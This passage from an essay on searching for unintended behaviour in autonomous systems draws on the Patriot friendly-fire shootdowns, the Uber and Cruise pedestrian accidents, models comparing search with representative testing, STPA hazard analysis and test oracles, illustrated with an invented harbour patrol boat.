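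The classification followed criteria in Patriot's computer that its programmers had based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The criteria were therefore very broad, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The crew had also complied with the rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that the American investigation agreed. So Patriot and its crew met the rules in a way that the people who wrote them would certainly have rejected. "Gaming" would be the wrong word, though, since nobody had trained Patriot to exploit its criteria.

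The aircraft also had a component fault. Its transponder, which should have answered the query, had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. But the inquiry listed seven other contributory factors, including crew training, missing identification codes at the battery, and flight routes planned without regard to where the batteries were. Changing any one of several of these might have saved the aircraft, so it is hard to single out one as "the fault", a difficulty Frankl and colleagues identified. The inquiry also thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 study gives a figure of less than ten seconds.

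The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before anything fired. Patriot could stay in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once, and one launched an interceptor. The interceptor's seeker searched for the supposed ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

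Reporting a missile where there was none would break any sensible requirement for a missile-defence radar. The launch itself was emergent behaviour, because the standby arrangement, the automatic mode and the order each made sense alone but together caused a launch that the man giving the order hadn't intended. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a simpler official conclusion, that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile.

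A trial that used only ballistic missiles as targets would have given Patriot a high score and revealed nothing about how it treated friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties around about 60 Patriot units, so the Defense Science Board estimates that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If, for illustration, there were three million observations and one in a million led to a wrongful shot, the army should have expected three such shots. In a behaviour search, testers could have looked for these shots directly by replacing a battery's live missiles with simulated ones and flying friendly aircraft with dead transponders towards it while an ordinary crew operated it.

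Several operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, so ignorance was only part of the problem. Hawley found that developers had not fully dealt with this in software upgrades and that operator training did not cover it. The programme assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but never tested whether they could. Hawley adds in his later paper that similar incidents still occur in operational tests, particularly when events depart from the script. Testers looking for unintended behaviour therefore have good reason to include unscripted events.

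### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* notes that the road was dry and street lamps lit it. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

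Uber had designed the car to drive itself on public roads, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over if it went wrong. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it first classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times, and never predicted that she would cross its path. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators as saying that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". KPBS (2019) adds that Uber had not designed the braking system to avoid a collision that was already imminent. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

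Whether the car violated a requirement depends on which requirements one considers. Anyone at Uber would have agreed that the car must not hit people, but the design had no rule for someone crossing in the middle of a block. Once a collision was imminent, the car left the emergency to the operator, as its engineers had designed it to.

The operator was looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. This was misuse in the ordinary sense, but it was also foreseeable, because few people can stay alert for long while watching a machine that seems to be driving well.

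Testers would not have needed much ingenuity to find this behaviour. Trials at marked crossings would have missed it, but a fair sample from the operational profile should have included jaywalkers, since people cross city streets everywhere. A tester could have found it sooner with a dummy, a bicycle and a closed road at night. According to Fortune, Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Even if that is right, it concerns one crash, and a tester would still want to try a person in a wheelchair or someone pushing a shopping trolley. The programme also needed to test its operators by recording how often they looked away on long, uneventful drives.

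### The Cruise dragging

The public account of the San Francisco accident of 2 October 2023 comes largely from investigators hired by the robotaxi company Cruise. Koopman (2024) bases his analysis of the accident on two reports, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel about who knew what and when, and a redacted technical report by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Exponent found that the car had detected and tracked her accurately up to then and could not have predicted the accident. The car braked slightly, hit her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* recounts that the car could have stayed there but drove on for about six metres at up to 12 km/h with the woman underneath.

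Cruise designed its cars to pull over to the kerb after some collisions, which is sensible when another car has scraped a door. This car misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. The sensors worked, and the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to one camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track her.

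If Cruise required its cars to tell a frontal impact from a side impact, the misclassification broke that rule. The pullover followed a rule but led to a result that everyone at Cruise would have rejected. If there was also a rule about people under the car, it had no effect, because the car had lost track of the woman under it.

Performance tests of collision avoidance would not have exposed this failure. The car avoided collisions reasonably well given how little time it had, and a simulation that ends at first contact leaves out the six metres the car travelled afterwards. Random driving would have had almost no chance of finding the failure either, because other cars very rarely throw pedestrians into a robotaxi's path. But the failure region probably includes other situations in which someone is under the car and the software has registered only a glancing blow, so a tester would not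 have had to imagine the other driver. A tester who let simulations run on after every collision, with the victim still in the scene, would have had a fair chance of finding the failure.

### Whose intention?

One objection to the definition is that "unintended" depends on whose intention is meant, and the F/A-18 launch shows that this is a real difficulty. Patriot's designers intended a ready launcher to fire in automatic mode, but the tactical director intended only to get a launcher ready. An army board recommended reprimanding him because he hadn't stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

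People may also intend different behaviour from a system because their interests differ. Harel and colleagues imagine a factory vehicle with an urgent, expensive delivery that a safety problem puts at risk. The decision is harder because the company that programmed the vehicle has its own business and legal risks. The manufacturer may want the vehicle to behave in a way that the customer considers too cautious.

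A programme can answer the objection by appointing someone, before testing starts, to judge which behaviour is acceptable. The port authority might appoint the harbourmaster and require him to consult the ferry company and record his reasons. When a tester brings him a recording of the boat stopped in the ferry lane, he decides whether that was acceptable, and his decision settles the question for that programme.

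This is a good practical answer, but it settles who decides without ensuring that the decision is right. The programme has no authority to accept some kinds of behaviour. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) stress in *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* that US military systems must comply with the law of armed conflict, so a manager's approval does not make behaviour that breaches that law acceptable.

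Anyone judging whether a behaviour was unintended also needs to know what the system did. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators only that its car had stopped after hitting a pedestrian, leaving out that the car had also dragged the pedestrian. California later suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging.

Consulting several people also helps because their disagreements can reveal a problem before any trial. Before the war, someone could have asked Patriot's designers and its tactical directors what should happen when a launcher in automatic mode goes from standby to ready. Their answers might well have differed, and asking would have taken very little effort.

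## Whether the search needs to be a separate activity

The port authority's testers could look for unintended behaviour while they measure the failure rate. The boat has to make its 299 transits anyway, and anyone who watches the recordings will see it stop in the ferry lane. A separate behaviour search takes extra nights on the range, hired vessels and engineers' time, so the people who want one must justify it.

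The argument for a separate search rests on four differences between the tasks. A performance tester samples situations in the proportions the boat will meet in service, while a searcher picks situations where she expects trouble. The performance tester stops after a planned number of transits, and the searcher stops when more effort no longer seems worthwhile. A clean transit counts in the boat's favour in a performance test but is a disappointment in a search. Finally, both tasks need the same boat, range and money, and a contract usually requires the performance test. If this is right, a programme that tries to do both in one test will do at least one of them badly, probably the search.

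Some software engineers have taken the opposite view. Frankl and colleagues describe Cleanroom, a development method whose users generally do not search for unintended behaviour at all. They rely on formal methods to prevent mistakes, then test the whole system on inputs drawn from the operational profile. Supporters argue that this reveals the remaining failures in proportion to their seriousness and also estimates reliability. Frankl and colleagues add that experienced developers of flight-control software are deeply disturbed by the idea of giving up their searches.

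### Two kinds of sample

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, compares the two tasks to driving lessons and a driving test. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres she finds difficult, whereas an examiner follows a set protocol that resembles ordinary driving. A learner who stalls on half her hill starts in a lesson will stall on a smaller share of her ordinary journeys.

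The same mistake is easy to make with the boat. Suppose it fails on 2 of 300 representative transits, or 0.67%. The testers then add 20 transits with hired tugs and barges, and it fails on 5 of those. The pooled figure is 7 failures in 320, or 2.2%. That is more than twice the permitted rate, but no real harbour has this mix of transits. Testers can sometimes correct for this by weighting each result by how often its situation occurs in service, but Zhao warns that no weighting can make up for situations that the sample left out.

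Results can pass freely in the other direction, because a searcher can study the recording of any representative transit without affecting the measured failure rate. However, she won't find many rare events in these recordings. If a rowing crew is out after dusk on one transit in ten thousand, the boat needs 29,956 representative transits for a 95% chance of meeting one, which would take about eight years at ten a night. If she can arrange for the boat to meet a crew on one transit in ten, it needs only 29. The Department of Defense warns that when a system contains "black box" software, its performance in untested scenarios is unknown, so a good record with ferries and yachts is little evidence of how the boat will behave around rowing crews.

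The difference in samples is therefore real, and it is the strongest part of the argument for separation.

### Success, stopping and money

Someone searching for unintended behaviour should change her plan as she goes. If the boat hesitates near a tug towing a barge, she will want to try a longer towline next, then a darker barge. Changing the plan this way in a performance trial would invalidate the estimate, because earlier results would determine which situations the boat met. But a searcher who had to finish 299 transits from a fixed list would waste most of them, so the two tasks need different stopping rules.

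Car makers face the same difficulty. They often test in chosen, difficult scenarios instead of accumulating miles, because demonstrating safety through mileage takes so much driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists four questions that current practice cannot yet answer, including when to stop testing and how much residual risk (the risk from failures not found, or found and not fully removed) remains. Engineers can measure what fraction of the listed scenarios they have covered, but that fraction doesn't translate into a probability of crashing, which someone still has to estimate another way.

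Both kinds of tester want a boat that misbehaves less once the builder has fixed what they found, so the claim that the two tasks count opposite results as success is weaker than it looks. The opposition becomes a problem when managers score people on those results. Myers's point about goals applies to searchers too, because someone judged by the number of findings will drift towards easy ones.

Finding a fault may be nearly worthless if the fault rarely causes a failure. In the 1980s, Edward Adams studied failures in large IBM software products and found many faults that would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Zhao estimates that these made up about one third of the observed faults, while Zhao and colleagues, citing an earlier report by Adams, put the share at over 60%. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while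 removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

Testing for unintended behaviour and testing performance compete for runs on the range, where only ten transits are possible each night. They hardly compete for runs in a simulator that completes thousands overnight, though engineers still need to examine the failures from both. Where the two tasks do compete, a programme has to know what it can learn from each transit.

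### Reliability after the fixes

Frankl and colleagues tried to answer this by comparing how reliable a program would be after testing with each method, once programmers had fixed every failure the testers saw. They call the methods "debug" and "operational" testing. Since defence testers use "operational testing" for trials with ordinary users, "search" and "representative testing" are clearer names here.

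Suppose a system has several failure regions. Region *i* has probability *q*ᵢ of causing a failure on any one occasion in use, and probability *d*ᵢ of causing one on any one test. The chance that it survives *T* tests undetected is (1 − *d*ᵢ)ᵀ. If it survives, it goes on contributing *q*ᵢ to the failure probability, and if it doesn't, it contributes nothing. The expected failure probability after testing and fixing is therefore

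Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ)ᵀ,

with the sum taken over all the regions. In representative testing, tests resemble use, so *d*ᵢ equals *q*ᵢ. A searcher tries to make *d*ᵢ larger.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A new version of the patrol boat has two failure regions. On 1% of transits it cuts behind a ferry and passes 49 metres from its stern. On 0.01% it meets a rowing crew after dusk, doesn't see them and runs them down. The testers have 100 transits. If they draw them all from the operational profile, the expected failure probability afterwards is

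0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.0001 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0038.

Now suppose they spend all 100 on a search. They suspect small craft, so they hire plenty of them and mostly leave ferries alone. A search transit has a 0.1 chance of exposing the rowing failure and a 0.001 chance of exposing the ferry failure. The result is

0.01 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + 0.0001 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0090.

The searchers are almost certain to find something, whereas the representative testers have only a 64% chance. But the boat started with a failure probability of 0.0101, so the search has barely improved it. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding failures but the system hardly gets more reliable.

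Even a searcher with very good intuition can be more likely than representative testing to find a failure, yet less likely to reach a reliability target. In another of their examples, a program fails on 1.5% of inputs. One region accounts for 1% and five small ones for 0.1% each, and the aim is to bring the total down to 1% or less in six tests. The searcher runs one test in each of six parts of the input space. She has a 50% chance of exposing each small region, 500 times the chance with a random input, and a 1% chance of exposing the large one. She finds at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with under 9% for representative testing, but she reaches the target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8%. To reach it, she has to remove either the large region or all five small ones, and only one of her tests can hit the large region, while any of the six representative tests can.

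A tester who was certain to expose every small region would always reach the target, but with modestly less skill she would do slightly worse than random sampling. Nobody can tell in advance how skilled she is on this program.

The comparison also changes with cost. Against a single failure region with small *q* and *d*, a search of *T*_D tests beats *T*_R representative tests when

*d* · *T*_D > *q* · *T*_R.

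For the rowing failure, *d* is a thousand times *q*, so searching is the cheaper way to find it if a search transit costs less than a thousand times as much as an ordinary one. For the ferry failure, *d* is a tenth of *q*, so a search transit would have to cost less than a tenth as much as an ordinary one.

Zhao and colleagues apply the model to cars and reach a similar rule for testers who divide the operational domain into *n* kinds of scenario and give each the same number of tests. If a failure can occur in only one kind, equal division makes it easier to find when that kind makes up much less than 1/*n* of driving, and harder when it makes up much more. Suppose the harbour testers list 50 kinds. Tows, at 0.4% of transits, would get five times as many tests as in a representative sample, and ferry crossings, at 30%, would get a fifteenth as many. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither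 scenario-based nor mile-based testing is always better.

The right choice can change during a single programme. Frankl and colleagues give a case with 20 failure regions in which the searcher is good at finding the most frequent one and poor at finding the rest. After 400 tests, the search gives an expected failure probability of 0.00226, slightly better than the 0.00250 from representative testing. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, representative testing has reduced the probability to 0.0007, while the search has levelled off at 0.0019.

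They also ask how a searcher should divide her attention if her total chance of hitting a failure region on each test is fixed. With one test, she should put all of it on the most frequent region. With more tests, she should look for less frequent regions too, and the best division makes *q*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ)ᵀ⁻¹ equal for the regions she divides it among. As the number of tests grows without limit, the best division approaches an equal split among all the regions. A programme with plenty of cheap simulated runs thus has more reason to look for rare failures than one with a few expensive nights on the water.

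The model assumes, among other things, that testers notice every failure and that each fix removes a whole region without adding new failures. The first assumption is doubtful for unintended behaviour. If the boat stops in the ferry lane on 1% of transits, 100 representative transits have a 63% chance of including at least one such stop. But a range-finder scores each stop as a pass, so the builder fixes nothing and the behaviour stays as common as before. Representative testing has its advantage with frequent failures only if somebody looks for more than the requirement covers. This requires someone with a wider brief to review the recordings, but no extra transits.

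### When some failures do more harm

The discussion so far has given a 49-metre pass the same weight as running down a rowing crew. Frankl and colleagues state that they measure a failure's importance only by its frequency, not its consequences. They suggest applying their results separately to failures of each severity.

Another way is to give each region a harm *h*ᵢ and calculate the expected harm per transit:

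Σ *h*ᵢ*q*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ)ᵀ.

If a 49-metre pass counts as 1 unit of harm and running down the crew counts as 1,000, representative testing leaves an expected harm of 0.103, nearly all of it from the rowing failure. The search leaves 0.009, which reverses the earlier result. The search leaves less expected harm than representative testing once the rare failure is about 54 times as harmful as the common one. The table adds a mixed plan, using the same invented numbers.

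| After 100 transits | All representative | All search | Fifty of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding any failure | 64% | Over 99.99% | 99.7% |
| Expected failure probability after fixes | 0.0038 | 0.0090 | 0.0058 |
| Expected harm per transit after fixes | 0.103 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

The mixed plan leaves the least harm because fifty search transits are enough to expose the rowing failure almost every time, and the other fifty prevent more harm when used to test the ferries.

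All this depends on the searchers having suspected small craft. The possibility of harm gives a programme a reason to search, but it doesn't ensure that the search will be effective. If the searchers had been thinking about tugs and had no chance of meeting a rowing boat, the search would leave an expected harm of about 0.109, slightly more than representative testing would.

When failures are already too rare for representative tests to hit, though, Frankl and colleagues consider searching the only method that offers some hope of improving the system. They add that searchers cannot show that they have succeeded. A buyer who needs evidence of the failure rate has to get it elsewhere, and below a certain rate, testing can't provide it at all.

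### The spread of results

An expected value is an average over many possible programs and test histories, but the port authority is buying one boat, so the variation around that average also matters. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) examines how widely results vary.

In their main example, programmers can make 10 serious mistakes, which each cause a failure on 0.2% of uses, and 20 minor ones, which each cause a failure on 0.002%. Each serious mistake has a 10% chance of being in a given program, and each minor one a 90% chance. Each test in the search has the same probability, 0.000135, of finding any given mistake that is present, whether serious or minor. After 16,384 tests, search and representative testing have reduced the average failure probability equally, to about a ninth of its starting value. But about 10% of the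 programs that went through the search still have at least one serious mistake, compared with practically none after representative testing.

With twice as many tests, the search leaves on average less than a sixth of the failure probability that representative testing leaves, but 1.2% of the searched programs still have a frequent failure region.

Even a better search may still leave more programs with large failure regions than representative testing does. Pizza and Strigini also consider an ideal searcher who knows where every possible failure region is, but not how large each one is or whether the program she is testing contains it. When the two methods are equal on average, 21% of the programs she tests still have a large failure region, compared with 3.5% after representative testing. They offer these results as conjectures from a few examples. They think representative testing would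 lose this advantage only if the search were better at finding every possible failure region, including the frequent ones.

This is a strong argument against relying on a search alone, since a buyer may prefer a predictable product to one that is better on average. It is a much weaker argument against searching at all, because "large" again means frequent. By their figures, an average program starts with 18 of the rare failure regions. After 16,384 tests, about 13 remain with representative testing and about 2 with the search. If the rare failures are the ones that kill people, representative testing leaves the more dangerous programs.

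### The case for testing together

Opponents of a separate search can argue that it wastes effort. Frankl and colleagues advise that a technique that keeps finding low-frequency problems may be counterproductive, because engineers have to diagnose and fix each one. But a search can allow for this. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) proposes a search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a neural network gets them wrong. The search would use the network's error gradient to find failures quickly, but would favour inputs that look natural and are likely under the operational profile. The failures it found would then have some effect on reliability in use.

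Filtering by frequency only works if the testers have an operational profile. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) gives the lack of a profile as one reason to search without regard to frequency, and the need to find rare bugs in systems that must be very reliable as another. For an autonomy programme, a sensible filter would weigh harm as well as frequency, so that it keeps rare but dangerous cases such as the rowing crew.

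Searching for unintended behaviour alongside other testing, rather than after it, can also save money. IDA, the institute for which Tate prepared his briefing, considers the normal sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests incapable of covering every decision an autonomous system could face. The Department of Defense recommends repeated testing from end to end, with evidence accumulating along the way. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department lists emergent behaviour among the things to test while developers are still working on the design, because late discoveries lead to costly rework.

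The most serious objection is that some methods serve both aims. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) describes one for neural networks. Checking a network's answers takes human labour, so engineers can check only a small sample. The method adapts the sample as results come in so that it includes many wrong answers, and it still yields an estimate of the network's accuracy. The sampling in *DeepSample* (2024) is likewise designed to expose as many failures as possible while giving an unbiased estimate of accuracy with as little variance as possible.

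These methods show that one campaign can sometimes do both jobs. They would suit the network that recognises vessels in the patrol boat's camera images, but they look less suitable for the boat as a whole. *DeepSample* selects from a large set of inputs that the network might receive in operation, and a person can give the right answer for each. The boat's own manoeuvres help to create the situations it meets, and nobody may have decided in advance how it should respond.

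Combining two methods is easier than finding one that does everything. Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013), in *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, proposed a combined approach to overcome the limits of representative testing where reliability must be high. In their probability model and simulations, this approach improved reliability. Bertolino, Miranda and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Is Better*, explain how the operational profile can improve tests that aim to cover a program's code, and how coverage can improve representative tests. They add that testers lack clear guidelines on how best to combine such methods.

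### What to separate

The runs used to estimate the failure rate have to be separate from those chosen to search for unintended behaviour. The port authority's testers should draw and fix the list of representative transits before the trial, and afterwards label every run in the log with the reason for choosing it. Searchers can use all the recordings, but the runs they choose should not count towards the failure rate unless the testers know how likely each situation was to enter the search and can correct for it.

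The reports should be separate too. The performance report gives a failure rate and its confidence limit. The search report lists the behaviours found, with an estimate of how often each would occur in the harbour and how much harm it would do. If the two were combined into one score, 300 clean transits could hide a behaviour that could drown a rowing crew, or a long list of trivial findings could get a good boat rejected.

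Searching for unintended behaviour and testing performance are tasks that each need their own stopping rule and some reserved money. The search budget should depend on how much worse the rare failures could be than the common ones. The programme should revise that budget as testing goes on, because whether the next transit is better used for searching or for testing performance can change.

The search and the performance test can share the boat, range, simulator, recordings, fault database and the engineers who diagnose failures. Whether the same people should plan both is a harder question. The two tasks don't need separate phases, but their order matters because every fix produces a new version of the boat. With forty nights on the range, the authority could search for ten, have the builder fix the faults found, and then spend thirty on the 299 representative transits. Searchers could keep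 working in the simulator throughout and review each night's harbour recordings. If they saw the boat stop in the ferry lane on the twentieth night, they would include it in the search report, and the authority would have to either accept the behaviour or pay for a fix and another thirty nights.

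## Choosing what to look for and recognising it

Searchers will find the rowing-crew failure only if they think of trying small craft, and they will report the stop in the ferry lane only if they recognise it as a failure. They therefore need a way to choose which situations to test, and a test oracle that covers more than the written requirement.

### Working backwards from losses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a form of hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts using STPA look for commands that could do harm, including when every part is working, whereas traditional hazard analysis concentrates on parts that might fail. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps, which the following invented example applies to the patrol boat.

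In the first step, the analysts list losses, which are anything the people with a stake in the system are unwilling to lose. The port authority might list injuries, damaged vessels, delayed ferries and missed patrols. The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. "The boat obstructs the ferry lane" is a hazard, but "a ferry is going too fast" is not, because the boat's designers don't control ferries. "The radar fails" is a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing causes at this stage because doing so makes it easy to overlook less obvious ones.

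In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. An operator ashore can start or abandon a patrol. The boat's software commands the engines and rudder, and receives data from the radar, cameras and GPS. Each controller, human or machine, has a process model (its current picture of the things it controls and their surroundings) and some way of choosing commands.

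The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

1. The controller does not give it when it should.
2. The controller gives it when it should not.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller ends it too soon or keeps it going too long.

In the fourth step, the analysts work out loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or why the system might fail to carry out a safe one. The process model may be wrong, for example. In his introductory slides, Thomas describes a Learjet 60 that crashed in South Carolina in 2008. A tyre exploded and damaged sensors on the landing gear, so the computer treated the aircraft as airborne. When the pilots tried to abandon the take-off and commanded reverse thrust, the computer increased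 thrust instead. Thomas notes that many factors contributed to the accident, but the control system operated "exactly as designed".

The table applies the last two steps to one of the boat's commands, "stop", and adds a test for each scenario.

| Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Does not stop when a towline lies across its path | The software tracks the tug and barge as unrelated vessels | Tow a barge across the route on lines of different lengths |
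| Stops in the ferry lane as a ferry approaches | The software stops for any object it cannot classify, wherever the boat is | Float an unfamiliar object beside the lane when a ferry is due |
| Stops too late to stay 50 metres from a yacht | Camera images arrive late when the processor is busy | Delay the images while a yacht crosses |
| Ends the stop while a swimmer is beside the hull | The swimmer leaves the camera's view and the software deletes the track | Let a dummy drift under the bow after the boat stops |

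The analysis also helps testers judge the results. They can reverse an unsafe control action to get a constraint, such as "the boat must not move off while a swimmer is beside the hull". They have to decide what distance counts as "beside", but they don't need to wait for a requirement about swimmers. In a doctoral thesis, Abdulkhaleq developed algorithms to automate part of this work, including generating test cases from STPA results.

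Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete, meaning that any unsafe command will fit one of them. Analysts can still miss a context in which a command would be unsafe, for instance if none of them knows that tugs tow barges. The loss scenarios can have gaps too. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for them, partly so that reviewers can find what is missing.

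STPA doesn't produce probabilities. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test Program*, found this helpful when they analysed a remotely piloted scale model of an airliner. Without probabilities, the team could not dismiss a scenario by saying the operator would never do that, so it had to ask when the operator might. But a programme with forty nights on the range can't try every scenario, so the searchers still need rough estimates of how often each might occur and how much harm it might do to decide what to try first.

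### The aircraft that a neural network flew

The US Air Force used STPA before it let a neural network fly a large uncrewed aircraft, the XQ-58A, in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the analysis. Engineers had trained the software agents by trial and error in simulation, while a separate programme developed the aircraft.

The aircraft already had several safeguards. Its flight computer clipped each of the agent's commands to a permitted range, and disabled the agent if the aircraft went outside set limits on speed or altitude. The agent could also disable itself, and a remote pilot could switch it off at any time. The analysts treated the agent as a black box that might do anything at any moment, and asked whether the safeguards would be enough. This let them study the danger without explaining the neural network.

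They found that the flight computer could let through unsafe combinations of commands, because it limited each one separately. It also ignored earlier commands, so a series of permitted ones could make the aircraft oscillate more and more. Because the limits were hard to change, testers could not try out the automatic cut-off without flying up to the real ones. The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing, and the display could show "autonomy mode" when the agent was not in control.

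According to the Department of Defense, which cites a 2023 paper by Bowers and Thomas, the team did this work after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures.

This is good evidence that the mandatory reviews had missed things that mattered, since the Air Force changed its procedures as a result. It is much weaker evidence for STPA, because there was no control group. The team held three sessions that took 11 days, including training, and a similar group of experts might have found many of the same issues in that time with another method, or just by talking to each other. The number of issues depends on how finely people divide them, and nobody knows how many the team missed. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook for the method he was assessing.

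A fairer trial would give two comparable teams the same documents and the same number of days, and have only one of them use STPA. Outside experts could then judge the combined list of issues without knowing which team found each one.

McCafferty and Bumgardner's study also lacked a control group. Their team analysed 33 commands and found 73 unsafe control actions. They concluded that STPA takes significantly more time than the usual hazard analysis for flight tests but is likely to identify more risks. Drawing the control structure was useful in itself because it showed that many of the team's assumptions about how the aircraft worked were wrong.

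To keep the work manageable, the analysis left out unsafe control actions that depended on several failures or on another unsafe control action. Testers who do the same could miss combinations of errors like the one that led Patriot to destroy an F/A-18 in 2003.

### Making things go wrong on purpose

Some problems can affect almost any computer system, so testers can test for them without a hazard analysis. In negative testing, they give the system invalid, unexpected or extreme inputs. In failure-path testing, they follow a sequence of events that could end in failure and check whether the system recovers, carries on with reduced functions or fails safely.

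For the patrol boat, an invalid input might be a GPS position in the middle of a desert. Testers could also cut the operator's radio link halfway across the ferry lane, or fill the boat's disk with camera recordings to see whether the steering software keeps running when it cannot write to its log. Wrong timing can be as dangerous as wrong data. If a radar reading arrives four seconds late, a ferry travelling at 20 knots is about 41 metres from where the software places it, which uses up most of the 50-metre margin.

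The boat's response to a fault needs testing too. Suppose it heads straight back to its berth when it loses the radio link. That route may cross a ferry's path or a towline, but a tester who cuts the link only in an empty harbour will see a sensible fallback and approve it. The tester should also cut the link when there is traffic around.

The Department of Defense includes fuzz testing in this work. In fuzz testing, a program generates large numbers of random or malformed inputs. The Department also recommends adding negative tests to the regression tests. It warns that complex systems have too many failure paths to map easily, and that the tests can raise false alarms. The tests can also miss failures that take time to appear. For example, if the boat's software gradually uses up its memory, it might pass every one-hour test and then crash nine hours into a night's work.

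### Judging behaviour without a requirement

Once a test has produced odd behaviour, testers have to decide whether it is bad. Software engineers call the difficulty of deciding this the oracle problem. Harel and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to specify even a simple goal, using the example of an employer who replaces a cleaner with a robot. The employer could describe the actions the robot should take, the kinds of dirt it should remove, or how the floors and shelves should look afterwards. Each description still leaves open whether the robot may unplug a lamp that is in the way, and how much risk of breaking something is acceptable.

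No single oracle can settle all such questions, but each of those compared in the table can settle some. The harbour examples are invented.

| Oracle | What it could reveal | Typical false alarm | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit oracle: an outcome that is bad for almost any system | The boat hits something, or its software crashes | The boat's fender touches the quay at its berth | Harm without a collision or crash, such as blocking the ferry lane |
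| Constraint from a hazard analysis | The boat stops in the lane as a ferry approaches | It stops there to avoid a capsized dinghy | Hazards that nobody listed |
| Metamorphic relation: a known change in the situation should affect behaviour in a known way | The boat speeds up when the tester adds fog | Fog makes it take an emptier route, where a higher speed is safe | Behaviour that is equally wrong in both runs |
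| Differential testing: two systems or versions face the same situation | The new version passes much closer to a moored yacht than the old one | Both distances are safe | Mistakes that both versions make |
| Anomaly detection: a run differs greatly from the others | The boat changes course far more often than usual | It is the first night of a regatta | Bad behaviour that is common |
| Log of internal decisions | The boat passes a tow safely, but its log shows two unrelated vessels | An odd label has no effect on the steering | Anything the log leaves out or records wrongly |
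| Human review | The boat circles an anchored yacht for ten minutes | The reviewer dislikes a safe but unfamiliar manoeuvre | Brief or subtle problems, and anything the recording omits |

Implicit oracles take the least work, because a simulator can check for collisions in thousands of runs overnight without anyone specifying what the boat should do. Constraints take more work but can reveal danger earlier, because an unsafe control action doesn't always end in harm. If the boat moves off beside a swimmer who happens to swim clear, a collision check finds nothing, but a constraint check still records a violation.

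Anomaly detection can be quite simple. The Department of Defense suggests measures such as the z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a result and the average. If the boat makes 40 course changes on an average transit, with a standard deviation of 10, a transit with 90 has a z-score of (90 − 40)/10 = 5 and is worth investigating. The investigation may find nothing wrong, because unusual behaviour can be acceptable. This method can also miss unacceptable behaviour that happens all the time. If the boat stops for every buoy on every transit, none of those transits will stand out.

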